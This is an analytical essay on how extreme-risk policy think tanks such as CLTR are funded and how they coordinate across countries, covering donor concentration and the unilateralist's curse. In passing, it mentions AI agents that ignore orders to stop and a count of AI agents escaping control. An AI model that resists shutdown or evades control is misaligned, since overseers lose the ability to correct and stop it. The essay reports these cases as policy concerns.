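Groups that advise diplomats and civil servants on extreme risks earn very little from that work. Officials rarely pay for the advice, and people spared a pandemic never learn who helped prevent it. The groups therefore rely mainly on donations, most of them from a small number of wealthy people and the funds that advise them.

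### CLTR's published income

CLTR's largest known early donor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2024, Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, committed much more. Longterm Wiki has a copy of CLTR's 10 October 2024 announcement of the grant.

| Source of money | Amount | Period |
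|---|---|---|
| SFF | More than $2.8 million | Up to June 2022 |
| Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | Up to June 2022 |
| A private foundation | More than £1 million | In CLTR's 2022 annual report |
| Open Philanthropy | £4 million | Three years, announced October 2024 |
| Open Philanthropy, matching other donations | Up to £3 million | Announced October 2024 |
| AISI, for the Observatory | Unclear | Prototype stage |

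Open Philanthropy gave its £4 million for general support, so CLTR can decide how to spend it. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, pays for many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Good Ventures' *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists the same grant, so adding the two entries together would count the money twice.

The matching offer gave CLTR a reason to look for other donors, but it reduces CLTR's dependence on Open Philanthropy less than one might expect. If CLTR raises X million pounds elsewhere, up to three million, Open Philanthropy's share of the total is

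(4 + X) / (4 + 2X).

If others give £3 million (X = 3), the share is 70 per cent. Without the match, their £3 million would have brought it down to 57 per cent, but CLTR would have had £3 million less to spend.

CLTR files its accounts under its legal name, Alpenglow Group Limited. Endole's *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a commercial summary of the company's filings, reports that CLTR had £3.84 million in cash on 30 November 2024, £1.08 million more than a year earlier. It had 15 employees, up from eight. Its net assets were only £272 despite the cash, probably because accountants treat a grant paid in advance as a liability until the recipient has done the work.

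The accounts do not include turnover, so they can't be used to confirm CLTR's yearly income. But £4 million over three years is about £1.33 million a year, or £89,000 for each of the 15 employees, so one donor may be paying for most of CLTR's work.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a non-profit company, not a charity, which makes small donations to it less attractive. CLTR tells donors that it cannot use Gift Aid, the scheme through which British charities reclaim £25 in tax on a £100 donation. But it also avoids the limits that charity law places on political work.

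It is unclear how much Pour Demain and the Simon Institute receive, and from whom. Swiss associations generally have no duty to publish accounts, whereas even small non-profit companies in Britain have to file theirs. The EU's Transparency Register offers a partial check on groups that work in Brussels, because non-profits that join must declare their budget and name their largest contributors.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, runs a fund for global catastrophic risks. According to the organisation's *2025 Impact Report*, the fund gave about $1.68 million to ten projects that year, but nothing to CLTR, Pour Demain or the Simon Institute. Founders Pledge also recommends CLTR to donors, who can give to it directly, so CLTR may have received money that is not in the fund's figures.

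### How a few donors divide the work

A large donor sees proposals from many countries, including unannounced projects, while a think tank in Bern knows only its own plans and perhaps those of a few partners. If two groups ask for money to write the same guide to DNA screening, the donor can pay for one guide and suggest another subject to the second group, or introduce the two. Over some years, such decisions produce an unplanned division of labour among the groups.

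SFF makes recommendations once or twice a year through a formal procedure called the S-Process, which combines meetings with an algorithm. In outline, advisers estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant, and software directs the next sum to the applicant with the highest estimate. The estimates usually fall as an applicant receives more. Suppose a report would be worth 10 points on its own, but 80 per cent of it repeats a report that a donor has just paid for. It would add only 2 points, so a report worth 3 points on a neglected subject would get the money first.

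Six of the ten grants Founders Pledge made in 2025 supported unofficial talks between experts or former officials. These talks often differed in the countries involved or the subjects covered. One grant paid for talks on nuclear weapons between Americans, Russians and Chinese, and another for talks on AI governance between Americans, Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese. Founders Pledge also spent $50,000 to help the Hoover Institution work with the Brookings Institution on Brookings' existing talks with Chinese experts, which avoided creating a rival series.

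But three of the six grants supported American-Chinese talks that included advanced AI, so donors do not always avoid overlap. They may want several channels in case one closes.

Donors also start projects themselves. Christian Ruhl, who helped lead the Founders Pledge fund, had researched how to limit a nuclear war after it begins. Founders Pledge then worked with the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis to develop a proposal on the subject, which received $400,000. Longview, another adviser to donors, says its grantmakers follow the field to fill gaps and can act on urgent opportunities within days.

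Donors can make larger grants by pooling their money, but this leaves applicants with fewer funders to approach. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview, PAX sapiens and Carnegie set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. Nearly 500 applicants answered its first call, and it funded 12 projects with a total of $5.44 million. If the four donors had judged the applications separately, one might have funded a proposal that the others rejected.

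A long list of donors does not guarantee a variety of views. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, but a single team of grantmakers decides where the money goes. Funders rarely publish the applications they decline, so it is hard to know how often a refusal prevents wasted work rather than a useful second opinion.

### The criticism of effective altruism

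Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where a given amount of money or work does the most good. Its followers often compare problems by their size, how few people are working on them and how much extra effort would achieve. This approach led many of them to malaria prevention, but it also favours work on rare disasters that few people study and that could cause enormous losses. Some followers also give great weight to future generations, so they consider human extinction far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors.

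Both Coefficient Giving and SFF have close links to the effective altruism movement. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is more reserved about it. Its *About* page lists "some of the ideas of effective altruism" among the organisation's inspirations, along with social justice and corporate risk management.

Politico reported in September 2023 that people connected to the movement were shaping Rishi Sunak's plans for AI, shortly before the Bletchley summit. A month later it reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that a focus on hypothetical catastrophes would lead politicians to neglect harms already happening, such as biased hiring software. They also suspected that licences for advanced models would protect the leading companies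 from smaller competitors.

The donors did have ties to those companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a pure non-profit, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic.

Opponents of regulation have more recently raised similar suspicions. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the American campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, compares AI safety experts to the specialists who advised social media companies on disinformation, work the group regards as censorship. It accuses the experts of using ties to government and industry to make themselves overseers of AI. One example is METR, which tests AI models and works with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the American government.

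The foundation also objects to the views of METR's chief executive on open borders, which have no bearing on the quality of METR's tests. It is reasonable, though, to ask who would benefit if governments made outside testing compulsory, since testing organisations would gain work and standing. Think tanks such as Pour Demain have also supported outside testing, but they have less to gain because testing is not their main work.

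Donors have certainly increased the attention governments pay to extreme AI risks, as many of their grants were meant to do. It is much less clear that this reduced attention to present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this question in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants worry more about catastrophes, but not less about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and a ministry with three AI specialists may still have to choose between the two subjects.

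Critics can point to AISI's move away from work on bias in 2025, although that also suited a government that wanted good relations with Washington. Some of the think tanks' proposals would help with both kinds of harm. A duty to report incidents, for example, could reveal a faulty hospital system as well as an AI agent that ignores orders to stop.

### How convincing the groups' replies are

CLTR responds to doubts about its independence by naming its funders in its annual reports and requiring donors to agree in writing that they have no influence over the outcomes of its work. These measures offer more assurance than a think tank with secret donors can, and they protect CLTR against a donor who tries to dictate a conclusion.

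Donors seldom need to do that, because they can choose groups that already agree with them and decline to renew a grant if they are disappointed. No written condition prevents this. Unrestricted money lets CLTR drop a project without asking permission, but the whole organisation then depends on the donor's next decision.

Positions that could cost a donor money are better evidence of independence. CLTR wanted ministers to be able to restrict access to advanced models, including those of Anthropic, in which Tallinn and Moskovitz had invested. A group that wanted to protect its donors' investments would have little reason to ask for such a power. An emergency order to switch off a model would hurt even a large developer, although other strict rules might favour large companies because they can afford to comply.

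Another reply is that official bodies, such as MI5 and the European Commission, now take the same risks seriously. This reply is convincing where the evidence comes from outside the groups and their donors, as with Covid-19 or the incidents that AI companies themselves reported in the summer of 2026. It is weaker where the groups helped with the official text. For instance, CLTR commented on drafts of the British defence AI strategy, so the strategy's reference to existential risk cannot count as independent support for CLTR's view.

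### Criticising a government that pays

AISI's funding of the Observatory raises a different problem, because CLTR is supposed to tell the British government when it is wrong. The OECD's entry on the July 2026 incidents describes the project as funded by AISI, but the amount is unclear. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund is open to non-profits and pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project. If the money came from this fund, CLTR received at most about 15 per cent of what Open Philanthropy's grant provides in an average year.

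The government supervises its grant recipients more closely, however. Staff at AISI help shortlisted applicants refine their proposals, usually over about two weeks. Recipients then attend regular progress meetings and are normally paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, so a small group needs other money to cover salaries until the grant is paid. British government grant rules also forbid recipients to spend the money on lobbying ministers or parliament, so CLTR has to pay for that part of its work from other income.

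CLTR has still criticised ministers in public, for example in its September 2025 report on AI emergencies. But that criticism was fairly easy to make, since new emergency powers would probably give AISI more to do. It would be harder for CLTR to say that AISI tests models badly or is too friendly with their developers.

That kind of criticism could soon be needed. Taylor (2026) reported in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI was treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. AISI depends on cooperation from AI companies, some of which may dislike what its grantees recommend.

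The funding could also make CLTR too alarmist, since a growing number of incidents strengthens the case for both organisations' budgets. In their paper on the Observatory, Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend further investment in this kind of monitoring. There is no sign that this incentive affected their counting, and they explained their method in detail. The method needs neither classified information nor the companies' cooperation, so a sceptic could repeat much of the work. CLTR could also continue the monitoring without AISI if another donor paid for it.

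Access to officials is probably worth more to an insider group than a grant of this size. Even if the government paid CLTR nothing, it would still have a reason to keep its criticism polite, because officials can stop sending it drafts or inviting it to meetings.

Established think tanks have long taken government money. Chatham House lists the British and Canadian foreign ministries, the Open Society Foundation and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation among its top institutional funders for the year to March 2025. Having several large funders makes it easier to risk offending any one of them. On the published figures, losing Coefficient Giving would hurt CLTR more than losing AISI.

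### If a major donor leaves

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, collapsed with it. The fund had started that February and had already committed more than $100 million, much of it to work on catastrophic risks. Grantees lost money they had planned to spend, and FTX's administrators later asked some of them to return what they had received.

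Shared donors make such a loss much more dangerous for the field. Suppose that each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of losing its main donor in a given year. If they have separate donors who decide independently, the chance that all five lose their main donors in the same year is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share one donor, the chance is one in ten, even though the average number of groups losing their main donor each year is 0.5 in both cases.

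The division of work makes this worse. A donor who avoids funding the same expertise twice leaves each subject with perhaps one specialist group, so no other group can take over when that group's money runs out.

Organisations can lose their funding when a donor changes priorities, just as they can when a donor goes bankrupt. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller fields, including the welfare of digital minds, and groups in those fields had few other funders to apply to. ORCG's food work nearly ended in 2025, at a time when donors were more interested in AI, though Argentina had at least as much reason as before to prepare for a nuclear winter.

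Even a committed donor's giving varies from year to year. According to Longterm Wiki, SFF gave $20 million in 2021, $16 million in 2022, $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. A group that hires permanent staff in a good year may have to dismiss them the following year.

CFG's *Annual Report 2025* announced a transition to a more diversified funding base, which will protect it best if the new donors do not all follow the same adviser. Reserves also offer protection. At an illustrative cost of £100,000 a year for each of its 15 employees, CLTR's £3.84 million would last about two and a half years, but some of that cash may have come from Open Philanthropy's grant, which will probably run out in 2027. Founders Pledge's fund had about $7.5 million unspent in December 2025, more than four times its grants for that year, so it could support several small groups through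 a bad year.

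## How work is shared across borders, and when sharing pays

Donors prevent some duplication by choosing which grants to make, but groups in different countries can also arrange the work among themselves. They can divide it by country, write together, endorse the same text, or rely on another organisation to connect them.

### Dividing work by country

The simplest arrangement is for each group to deal with its own government and leave other countries to other groups. This takes no joint budget and few meetings. IISD's *Form follows Function* (2001), a guide to running knowledge networks, recommends a similar division of work, in which each organisation sticks to its strengths and lets its partners do the rest.

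In 2021, the Simon Institute's founders, Stauffer and Seifert, left American and British policy to existing groups. They also divided the work by function. Research centres such as the one in Cambridge would continue to supply knowledge about catastrophic risks, and the institute would help diplomats and officials use it. They thought CLTR was already doing something similar for British policymakers. They postponed work in Brussels, but were in touch with people there and expected to support similar work if their own succeeded.

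This was one group's decision and bound nobody else. But it was well informed, since Stauffer and Seifert had shown their plan to several people in the field before publishing it, and the executive director of the Cambridge centre sat on their board. In the discussion that followed, MichaelA suggested that the field needed a portfolio of efforts covering different risks, technologies, countries and periods, and Seifert agreed.

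If every group chooses its own work, some risks can still be neglected. A French engineer, for example, found almost nobody working on the most severe biological risks. Dividing work by country also does little to help with questions that have the same answer everywhere. A British group and a Swiss group both need to know whether an AI model could help someone make a dangerous virus, and neither can find out by studying its own country's laws.

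### Writing one report together

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) now gives a shared answer to some of those questions. It reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The governments at the Bletchley summit started the series, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it.

Several think tanks contributed staff to the report. Richard Moulange of CLTR was in the writing group. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, was one of four core writers. His colleague Daniel Privitera advised Bengio while the team planned the report between February and July 2025. Malcolm Murray of the French non-profit SaferAI led a chapter. Kwan Yee Ng came from Concordia AI, which works in China and Singapore.

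Outside specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. The reviewers included CLTR and Good Ancestors. The writers decided which comments to accept.

Bengio and colleagues made no policy recommendations in their report, which makes it easier for governments with very different policies to support it. National groups can then make recommendations for their own countries. CLTR, for example, can use the shared evidence on loss of control to explain which British law needs to change. Bengio and colleagues also dropped subjects that the previous edition had covered, such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly so that the new one would complement the work of the UN's scientific panel on AI rather than duplicate it.

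The list of names shows that staff of CLTR and the KIRA Center took part, but not which passages they wrote or what they changed. Shared evidence also goes out of date, so a group has to update a figure before using it in a briefing several months later. For example, the February 2026 edition reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

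### Endorsing one text

Organisations can also agree on recommendations without writing them together from the start. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came out in December 2025 with endorsements from 14 bodies. INHR, a US-registered non-profit with a Geneva branch, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, jointly run unofficial talks on military AI between American, Chinese and other experts. The endorsers included Johns Hopkins' health security centre, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, St Petersburg State University, a military think tank in India, and IBBIS, which had also signed the joint biosecurity briefing in Brussels.

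The text contains 20 recommendations. INHR and the other endorsers wanted governments to set rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA, test AI models for dangerous biological abilities, and name one agency as the contact for other governments. They also wanted a way for scientists to advise members of the Biological Weapons Convention on AI.

The mix of countries is the text's main strength. American and Chinese officials can easily dismiss a proposal for joint rules from the other country, but it is harder to dismiss one that institutions in both countries support. That support doesn't mean either government agrees. The experts took part as individuals, and INHR warns that the recommendations do not necessarily reflect all of their views. Endorsing a text can also take little effort, perhaps an afternoon's reading, so a long list of endorsers is weak evidence that they will do any further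 work.

### Bodies that connect others

A connecting body, or hub, spends much of its time finding out what others are doing and passing it on. The Effective Institutions Project (EIP), founded in 2021, tries to improve the decisions of powerful institutions, including AI companies and governments. On a fundraising page, EIP says it collects information from many sources and turns it into opportunities for partners in its network.

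Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance* describes how EIP introduced AI companies to safety researchers and, with two partners, held a workshop for funders who planned to distribute hundreds of millions of dollars for AI research and advocacy in 2024. EIP also planned a six-session course for donors. It says it works with funders and civil society groups around the world to "coordinate efforts, share knowledge". The examples described mostly concern donors, though, and it is unclear whether EIP has ever helped two national think tanks divide a piece of work.

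The best documented case of duplication is in unofficial diplomacy. According to Founders Pledge's *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, several organisations invited leading Chinese AI experts to separate talks on similar subjects, while other important subjects got no talks at all. The organisers had started independently and could not see what the others were doing. To address this, Founders Pledge funded a forum called the Conclave, which is to meet twice a year at the National Academies in Washington. Organisers will compare recent talks and plan future ones with American officials and the main funders, while keeping the confidentiality they promised participants.

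The problem was a lack of information, so this is a sensible use of a hub. An organiser who learns that a Chinese expert has just spent two days discussing AI and nuclear weapons can choose another subject. But Founders Pledge, which paid for the forum, was describing a plan, and its description does not show that the forum has prevented any duplication yet.

Hubs can also serve a single event. For the 2027 summit in Geneva, ICT4Peace and the conference GenAI Zürich collected 55 written submissions, 52 of them substantive, and combined them with the results of the April workshop in Zurich, according to ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap*. The Swiss government could then read one report instead of 55 submissions. But the hub that writes the report decides which points to keep, which gives it some power over the groups it serves.

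Larger policy fields have more formal arrangements. Think7's *Coopérer dans un monde fragmenté* (2026) counts about 50 think tanks in the network's work for the G7, which recognises Think7 as its official channel for research institutes. The members work in subject groups. The European Council on Foreign Relations leads four of them, including one on AI for middle powers, according to IDDRI, a French institute that helps run Think7. National groups on extreme risks have no comparable official system.

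### What research on networks can show

Political scientists have studied think tanks in other fields for much longer. Stone's *The New Networks of Knowledge* distinguishes networks of similar research institutes from policy networks, in which think tanks work with other kinds of organisation. The Brussels response on synthetic DNA, signed by think tank staff and employees of a DNA company, came from something close to a policy network. If the Commission adopts the response's demands, a think tank will find it even harder to claim the credit, because officials may have listened mainly to the company.

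The strongest evidence that a network can affect policy comes from research on the tobacco industry. Smith, Thompson and Lee (2016), in *The atlas network*, used documents from tobacco companies and think tanks to show how the industry gained influence over health policy by working with a network of American think tanks. Such documents can show who asked for what, and when. *Think tank output as media input* (2025) describes a similar pattern in climate policy, where free-market think tanks spent time and money spreading strategies against climate action from one country to another.

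Published membership lists give weaker evidence. Plehwe (2016), in *Behind Austerity*, examined 190 think tanks in six networks linked to European political parties and classed 21 as clearly in favour of austerity, the policy of cutting public spending to reduce debt. Plehwe, Neujeffski and Krämer (2018), in *Saving the dangerous idea*, argue that such networks help explain why austerity survived so much criticism. This is plausible, but membership lists cannot show that a finance minister would have chosen a different budget without the networks.

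Good connections also do not guarantee results. On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* describes how, in Peru, former directors of two leading think tanks ran the education ministry during most of the country's long school closures, yet education experts still failed to get the closures lifted. Outsiders with less access may also fail, however well they coordinate, and their failure would not prove that coordination was useless.

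No study of extreme-risk groups seems to use internal documents in this way. None of the groups appears to have published how many weeks it saved by sharing work, or which projects it dropped because somebody else was doing them. It is also unclear how often CLTR and Pour Demain consult each other before they start a project.

A few remarks suggest more contact than the published texts show. Stauffer and Seifert wrote that people inside the UN, the EU and the United States supported them but could not say so publicly because of their jobs. In the same discussion, Seifert praised a *Guardian* article by Toby Ord as part of a "well-coordinated multilevel strategy", because it fitted British plans for a health security agency in which some people from the effective altruism movement seemed to be involved. He did not say who had coordinated the strategy or how he knew. Phone calls and shared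 drafts leave no public record, so there may be a lot of informal coordination or very little.

### When sharing saves time

In a hypothetical case, five groups in five countries each want to publish a guide to screening DNA orders. Each group needs six weeks to analyze how screening works and how people evade it, which is the same for every country, and two weeks to adapt the guide to national law. If the groups work separately, they need 5 × (6 + 2) = 40 weeks of work in total.

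Suppose instead that one group does the common analysis for all five. The groups now have to agree on its scope, exchange drafts and answer questions, which takes half a week for each pair of groups. Five groups form ten pairs, so the total is

6 (analysis) + 5 × 2 (adaptation) + 10 × 0.5 (contact) = 21 weeks.

Sharing saves 19 weeks, nearly half. In general, let n be the number of groups, A the weeks of common analysis and c the weeks of contact per pair. The groups avoid n − 1 repetitions of the analysis but have to maintain n(n − 1)/2 contacts. The adaptation takes the same time either way and drops out. The time saved is therefore

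(n − 1)A − c × n(n − 1)/2 = (n − 1)(A − cn/2),

which is positive when A is greater than cn/2. In the example, cn/2 is 1.25 weeks, so sharing a six-week analysis clearly pays. Sharing a one-week analysis would not: the groups would need 16 weeks together and 15 apart.

Under the same formula, sharing stops saving time when too many groups take part, because each new member saves one repetition of the analysis but needs a contact with every existing member. With 24 groups, cn/2 reaches six weeks and the saving disappears. A hub solves this problem because each group needs contact only with the hub, which cuts the total contact time from cn(n − 1)/2 to cn.

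| Groups | Pairs | Weeks of contact without a hub | Weeks of contact through a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 45 | 22.5 | 5 |
| 24 | 276 | 138 | 12 |

A hub would cut the five groups' work from 21 weeks to 18.5, but somebody also has to run it. If that took three weeks, the total would be 21.5, slightly more than without a hub. Five groups can manage with phone calls and a shared folder, while ten or more would probably gain from a coordinator.

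In practice, analysis is seldom equally useful in every country. If the other four groups could use only half of it and each had to redo three weeks of work, the total without a hub would be 33 weeks. Sharing would still save time, but much less. *Transfer and translation of policy* (2012) stresses that local conditions change a policy when one country borrows it from another, so somebody has to reinterpret it. Advice about ministers' emergency powers needs this reinterpretation, as Global Shield found when it moved from American to Australian law, but the biology of a virus does not. Groups should therefore share scientific work first and expect to do most of the legal work themselves.

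### When repetition is useful

The second, third and fourth analyses are useful if the first contains a mistake, but the calculation assumes they are worthless. Suppose a team has a 10 per cent chance of making a serious error. If two teams work independently, the chance that both make one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But if the second team starts from the first team's data and assumptions, it may repeat the error.

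An independent check is worthwhile when the expected damage it prevents is greater than the work it takes. Suppose a paper has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious error, and a six-week check would catch 80 per cent of such errors. The check then has an 8 per cent chance of preventing one (0.1 × 0.8), so it is worthwhile if the error would do damage equivalent to more than 75 weeks of work (6 / 0.08). A wrong claim about how many AI agents are escaping control could easily do that much damage, because several governments might base new laws on it, but a wrong date in a background paper would do far less. CLTR's incident count would be a good one for another group to repeat, preferably with evidence from somewhere other than X.

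Local credibility is another reason to repeat work. An Argentine disaster official may trust a report more if its writers have studied Argentina's harvests and can answer questions in Spanish. Much of the analysis may already be available in English, but a local group that has worked through it can defend it in a meeting more easily than someone who has only translated it.

An official may also take a message more seriously after hearing it from several sides, as Good Ancestors found in Australia. In November 2026, the director of the Global Network Initiative, a human rights organisation, compared four recent open letters on AI governance under the title "Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches". The initiative had helped to organise a letter from a coalition of 80 a month earlier, according to its *Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI governance (MAP-AI)*. Several letters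 can show politicians that very different people are worried, but they can also let politicians choose the mildest letter and claim to have responded.

The Global Network Initiative (2026) has been recruiting since September for three international working groups, run with a university centre in Delhi, where organisations can develop AI policy proposals together. This could combine the advantages of both approaches if members agree on the facts but make their own arguments to their own governments, because letters that repeat the same argument add little evidence, however many people sign them.

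### The unilateralist's curse

Coordination matters for another reason when a single group can do harm that the others cannot undo. Suppose that five groups all learn of a way to get dangerous DNA past suppliers' checks. Publishing it would put pressure on ministers to close the gap, but might also teach an attacker how to use it. Assume that publication would in fact do more harm than good, and that each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it wise. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is

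1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even when every group is careful, unbiased and wants what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth that price.

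In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, each group estimates the true value V of a step with a random error. If F is the distribution of these errors, a group mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N groups does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each group has about a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong, and with four groups the chance that at least one acts is about half.

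The groups can reduce the danger in several ways:

- They can share their evidence and reasons before anyone acts, which may reveal why one group is more optimistic than the rest.
- They can vote and accept the result. In the DNA example, the chance that at least three of the five groups are wrong is under 1 per cent, if their errors are independent.
- They can give the decision to an existing authority, such as a regulator.
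- Each group can demand a larger expected benefit before it acts alone. In one version of the model, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero with two groups and a full one with four.

The last method works even if the groups cannot talk to each other. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, similarly argues that the curse does not affect everybody, because an agent who knows about the problem and allows for its own fallibility can avoid much of it. The argument is right about ideal reasoners, but a small think tank would have to guess how many others know the secret and how good their judgement is.

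Scientists have used collective restraint successfully. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. Sharing information is harder when the information itself is dangerous. A group that circulates a method for evading DNA checks to ask whether to publish it has already taken some of the risk of publishing.

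*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues the opposite case and observes that people often bring up the curse to stop others from acting. History partly supports this view. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that past societies may have been too obedient for other reasons.

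Whether a think tank should consult groups in other countries before acting depends largely on whether anyone else can stop the harm. CLTR did not need their permission to propose emergency powers over AI, because British ministers could reject a bad proposal. Nobody can withdraw a published recipe. Public campaigns fall between these cases. MichaelA thought some existing campaigns about the long-term future were likely enough to backfire that their organisers should have analysed them more carefully first. For example, a campaign that makes AI safety look like one party's cause could damage every group that works with the other parties. Groups should consult each other before steps like these, but they do not need to clear every briefing.

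### The costs of coordination

Consultation can lead to groupthink, in which people who talk mostly to each other stop questioning their shared beliefs. The field is small, and the informal reviewers of the International AI Safety Report included Jess Whittlestone and Simon Mylius, who have both written for CLTR, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre, and Jaime Sevilla, who helped announce ORCG's first team. If they share a mistaken assumption, it can reach several governments at once. Bengio and colleagues limited this danger by also recruiting Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI. National groups that share an analysis could ask at least one competent sceptic to review it.

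Agreement takes time. INHR's working group on AI and biology began in May 2024, and its recommendations came out 19 months later. AI developers released several generations of models in that period. The text also had to suit institutions in countries with very different policies. For instance, INHR asks governments to "consider under what circumstances" regulation of openly distributed models might be appropriate, wording that commits no one to any action. CNAS helped draft the text but could not endorse it, because it never endorses texts as an institution.

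The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a joint text needs every group's approval, because the most pessimistic group then decides whether it is published. If each of five groups has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council. Groups can avoid the problem by letting those who agree publish without the rest, as INHR did with CNAS, or by agreeing on the facts and making recommendations separately.

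A hub creates a single point of failure. It can also fade without outsiders noticing. The Stockholm Network, which connected free-market think tanks across Europe from the 1990s, had been fairly inactive since 2010, yet Plehwe found in 2016 that its website still listed 119 members. Like the groups it connects, EIP depends on donations, and it told donors that their next commitments would largely determine how many people it could hire. Groups that rely on a hub should keep their own copies of shared work and a few direct contacts, even though these take time that the formula counts as waste.

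Coordinated proposals from abroad may also look like a foreign campaign. *Management of Conflicts of Interest in WHO's Consultative Processes* describes submissions by 21 think tanks to a World Health Organization (WHO) consultation on alcohol. A reader who saw only their names might have taken the submissions for 21 independent opinions, but all the think tanks were members of the same international body, the Atlas Network. The network had stopped naming its donors, though earlier annual reports showed money from British American Tobacco. The paper treats the submissions as an apparent breach of WHO's rules on contact with the tobacco industry.

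Extreme-risk groups share donors, many of them American, and some have proposed similar rules in several countries. An opponent could easily present that as outside interference, especially if the groups had hidden their cooperation. They can protect themselves by naming their partners and funders on each joint text, as INHR did with Founders Pledge and CNAS. They should also adapt anything they send to a national consultation to that country, since a ministry that receives the same paragraphs from five groups has reason to count them as one response.
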